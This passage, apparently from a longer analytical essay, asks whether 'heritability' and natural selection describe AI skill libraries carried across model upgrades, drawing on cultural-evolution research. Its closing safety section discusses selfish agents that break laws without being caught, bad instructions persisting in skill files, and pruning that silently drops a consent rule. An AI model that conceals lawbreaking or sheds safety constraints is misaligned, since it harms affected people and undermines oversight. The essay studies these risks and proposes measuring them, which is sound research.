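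It is debatable whether an unedited skill has offspring. It could equally be described as the same individual in a new environment, like cuttings from one shrub planted in different soils. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which some individuals die and none reproduce, and largely agrees with those who deny that such culling alone is natural selection. The same reasoning applies to a library that its owner only prunes. The slope is still worth calculating because it can be used to predict the new gains whatever we call the relationship.

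### Two figures that are not heritability

Retained gain compares how much an old skill and one made for the new model each help the new model. Heritability instead compares the gains from many skills under the old model with their gains under the new one. If skills made for the new model in the example would add 10 points on average, the old skills' average of 8 is a retained gain of 80%. Retained gain would still be 80% if all four old skills added exactly 8 points, but the slope would then be zero. GPT-5.2's retained gain of about 88% in CoEvoSkills is therefore compatible with high, low or zero heritability.

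The other figure comes from *Beyond Gain*, in which Wang and colleagues divided the variation in four models' scores by source. The skill together with its task accounted for 62%, the pairing of skill and model for 15%, and the model's overall strength for 0.4%. The 62% resembles the older sense of heritability, the share of variation that comes from genes.

But these scores come from runs in which the models never saw the skills. The 62% mostly means that a task that is hard for one model without help is usually hard for the others too. That is evidence about which skills several models are likely to need, but not about how much the skills help them.

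The gains may not divide up in the same way either. Across the 124 skills that Wang and colleagues scored on two tasks, the aided and unaided scores shared 87% of their lasting variation, which cancels out when the unaided score is subtracted from the aided score to give the gain.

This makes heritability hard to measure. Errors in the old gains flatten the slope, even if the skills' true value carries over completely. The gain's reliability was 0.80 when the same task was repeated but only 0.15 when the task changed. If an owner measured every skill once on one task and once on another, using the same model, the slope would be roughly 0.15.

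Using the same tasks for both models avoids most of this noise, but the result then applies only to those tasks. By the standard formula for averaging test scores, an owner would need about 23 tasks per skill to raise the reliability from 0.15 to 0.80, assuming that further tasks behaved like the first two. Measuring the old model twice would also help, because the slope between its two sets of scores could serve as the benchmark. An owner could start with the released scores for Qwen3.6-27B and its successor Qwen3.8-27B.

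### Whether the biological term misleads

Biological inheritance is usually faithful but not perfect, and mutations arise whether or not they would be useful. An unedited skill file is copied exactly, so copying creates no new variation for selection to act on. Variation comes from edits, which a person or a model makes to improve the skill. If skills get better over several upgrades, the cause may be this editing rather than the selection that the word "heritability" seems to imply.

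Nettle (2020) makes this argument about culture in general in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, using simulations of how songs change. Each generation has 1,000 singers, and each new singer learns from five singers in the previous generation. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attract more learners, who copy them accurately on average. In another, learners choose their teachers at random but simplify the songs slightly. In a third, learners prefer teachers with complex songs but forget so much that the songs still become simpler.

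The average song becomes simpler at almost the same rate in all three simulations. Selection causes the change in the first, plays no part in the second and works against it in the third. Nettle concludes that in culture, a steady change towards useful forms is not evidence of selection. In genetics it usually is, because copying introduces very little bias.

Nettle also objects that a cultural item may have too many parents for ancestry to mean much. The objection applies less to a file that an owner moves unchanged from one model to the next, which has one parent, than to a skill that a model merges from dozens of trajectories, lessons from other projects and its own general knowledge. With so many parents, the merged skill may have no old gain to plot against the new one.

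Godfrey-Smith's account of natural selection leaves room for directed editing. He argues that selection can act on variation already aimed at improvement, although it then explains less of the result. He also sees no important theoretical difference between natural and artificial selection. A few definitions do require random variation, including one he cites from a 1999 paper that Lewontin himself wrote with Joseph Fracchia. *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?* also questions the contrast between random and directed variation, arguing that biological variation itself ranges from one to the other.

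Acerbi and Mesoudi point out that cultural evolution researchers have modelled directed change, under the name "guided variation", alongside selection-like processes since the 1980s. They regard faithful copying and reconstruction as two ends of a continuum, and they see how much each contributes as a question for experiments.

The answer can also depend on the unit chosen. In one of their examples, a person who holds three ideas passes two of them on unchanged. This is selection if the unit is the idea, since two were kept and one was lost, but transformation if the unit is the person's whole set of ideas. Rewriting the seven-line sales skill for a stronger model is ambiguous in the same way, because the owner kept some lines and dropped others but also produced a different skill.

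In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin concedes that innovation and transformation are hard to tell apart, but resists treating all transformation as guided variation. *Culture without copying or selection* keeps the two separate partly because guided variation leads towards improvement, whereas people may also change things in a consistent direction that does them no good. *What are cultural attractors?* reports broad agreement that cultural transmission both preserves and transforms, but also warns against merging the two approaches.

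Skills can be edited consistently and with a purpose without getting better. AutoSkill tended to add general material mostly unrelated to the failures it was supposed to fix, and 30 rounds of rewriting without feedback lowered scores on average.

In GRASP, untested edits raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on familiar types of task by at most 23 points, and keeping only the edits that passed a test added at least another 25. The edits were directed in both cases, so selection contributed at least as much as editing did in this system.

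Heritability as a slope is therefore still a valid way to check whether old test results predict new ones, since it makes no claim about why skills change. The objection does apply to explaining a library's improvement by natural selection without measuring the effect of editing. In culture research, Eriksson and Coultas had some participants retell stories and others choose which stories to pass on without changing them. Nettle discusses these experiments, as do Acerbi and Mesoudi. A comparable test for skills would let one group of libraries change only by editing and another only by pruning.

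### Selection and AI safety

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI systems themselves. It argues that companies will create variation by adapting AI agents to different purposes. New agents will resemble earlier ones because developers modify, imitate or learn from existing ones. The agents that work best will spread as competitors copy them.

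Hendrycks expects this competition to favour selfish agents, meaning those that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it, so it will sometimes perform better, and companies under enough competitive pressure will adopt it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument more briefly.

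Skill libraries give models a way to inherit behavior that doesn't depend on their weights. Hendrycks mentions inheritance through agents that copy or imitate their predecessors, and through new models that reuse old architectures and training data. A skill file can carry a behavior from one company's model to another's, even if their weights have nothing in common. Replacing a model that behaves badly therefore won't remove a bad instruction from its library, and a successor that follows instructions more closely may carry it out more reliably.

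Selection could also weaken a skill's constraints without anyone intending it. For example, if no test exercises the consent rule in Zhan and colleagues' camera skill, an owner who prunes by score alone might drop the rule to save tokens. Hendrycks also warns that merely appearing useful can help a system spread. GPT-5.4 appeared to favor polished general advice when it judged skills, which fits that concern.

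None of this establishes that harmful skills spread more than harmless ones. The transfer experiments measure task success, so even a high slope would show that usefulness persists across models, not that selfish behaviour does. Skills also spread only when people or agents choose to copy them, and an owner can select for skills that keep the consent rule by testing for it.

Hendrycks's condition for inheritance is also very easy to meet, because he counts any similarity between successive versions as retention. He holds that natural selection needs only variation, retention and differences in fitness. A slope of 0.01 would meet his condition for inheritance, but by the breeder's equation it would produce almost no response in one generation. In Brandon's example, all three conditions hold and nothing changes. Hendrycks could answer that small responses add up, since AI systems may pass through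 many generations in a short time. Skills do change quickly, with a median of less than three days between versions in the public repositories sampled for *Agent Skill Evolution*.

Fast revision could make skills safer or less safe, because each revision is also a chance to remove a harmful line or restore a missing rule. Selection might favour skills with weaker constraints while the models that rewrite them keep putting the constraints back, as with Nettle's third group of singers, and the outcome would depend on which effect was larger. Researchers could measure both effects by adding lines to a library that raise test scores but loosen a safety rule, then counting how many survive when an owner prunes by score and how many survive when a new model rewrites the files.
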